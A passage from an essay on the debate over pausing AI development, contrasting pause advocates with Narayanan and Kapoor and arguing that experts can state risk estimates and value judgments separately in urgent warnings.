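| Question | Advocates of a pause | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon will AI transform society? | Possibly within a few years | Over decades | Empirical |
| Can people control very capable AI? | Companies are not on track to | Yes, largely with familiar methods | Empirical |
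| What would tight restrictions do? | Give researchers time to make AI safe | Concentrate power and weaken resilience | Empirical |
| What can justify restricting development? | A serious chance of catastrophe, even if experts dispute it | Reasons that do not depend on beliefs reasonable people can reject | Value judgment |

The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt the empirical part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly transform the whole economy, even if the labs make rapid progress. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will speed up AI research, because labs can use new systems the day they invent them. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. The breach at Hugging Face is harder to classify. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook could blame OpenAI's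 carelessness, as critics of the UN panel did. Advocates of a pause can reply that OpenAI had every reason to take ordinary precautions and still did not.

One could ask each side what it would support if the other were right about the facts, to see how much of the dispute is about values. Advocates of a pause would probably drop the word "urgent" if they became convinced that AI would take decades to transform society. Narayanan and Kapoor might well accept stronger restrictions if they expected companies to lose control of AI next year. But as long as experts disagreed about that risk, Narayanan and Kapoor's political principle would still count against a ban, and no forecast alone could persuade them to abandon the principle.

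### Urgent warnings and labelled judgments

An advocate might object that separating findings from value judgments weakens an urgent warning. Someone who smells smoke in a theatre should shout "Get out!" without first explaining that the advice depends on valuing survival. If companies could lose control of AI within a year or two, careful distinctions might make the danger sound academic. An opponent who admits no value judgments would then seem to have science on their side.

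The theatre is a special case because everyone inside wants the same thing and loses almost nothing by leaving. Pielke's tornado example is similar. A halt to AI development would take money from some people and possibly medicines from others, and many of them do not believe the danger is real. They are entitled to know whether they are rejecting the claim that AI is dangerous or the recommendation to halt it.

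An expert can also separate the estimate from the value judgment in everyday language. For example, a researcher could say: "I think there is about a one in ten chance that we lose control of AI in the next decade. Other experts put it much lower. I don't think anyone has the right to take even a one in a hundred chance with everybody's lives, so I want governments to stop this now." This takes about 15 seconds to say and is more alarming than the one-sentence statement of 2023. A listener who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can ask for evidence, and one who would accept a greater risk can dispute the claim about what anyone has the right to do.

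The experiments on advocacy give this reply some support, since Kotcher and colleagues' fictitious climate scientist did not lose credibility merely by recommending a policy. The studies of bisphenol A are less encouraging, because a scientist who admits a priority can lose the trust of people who don't share it. No one seems to have tested labelled warnings about AI, but an advocate who expects to speak mainly to opponents has some reason to worry.

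Labels are more of a problem for coalitions than for individuals. People who wanted to stop building advanced AI signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 alongside people who were building it. They could agree only because the statement left out how much risk was acceptable and what to do about it. If the organisers had added those premises, they would have lost many of the signatories who made it newsworthy. They could have kept the sentence and asked each signatory to add a line about what they wanted governments to do, which would have shown the public at the time how little the signatories agreed on beyond the warning.
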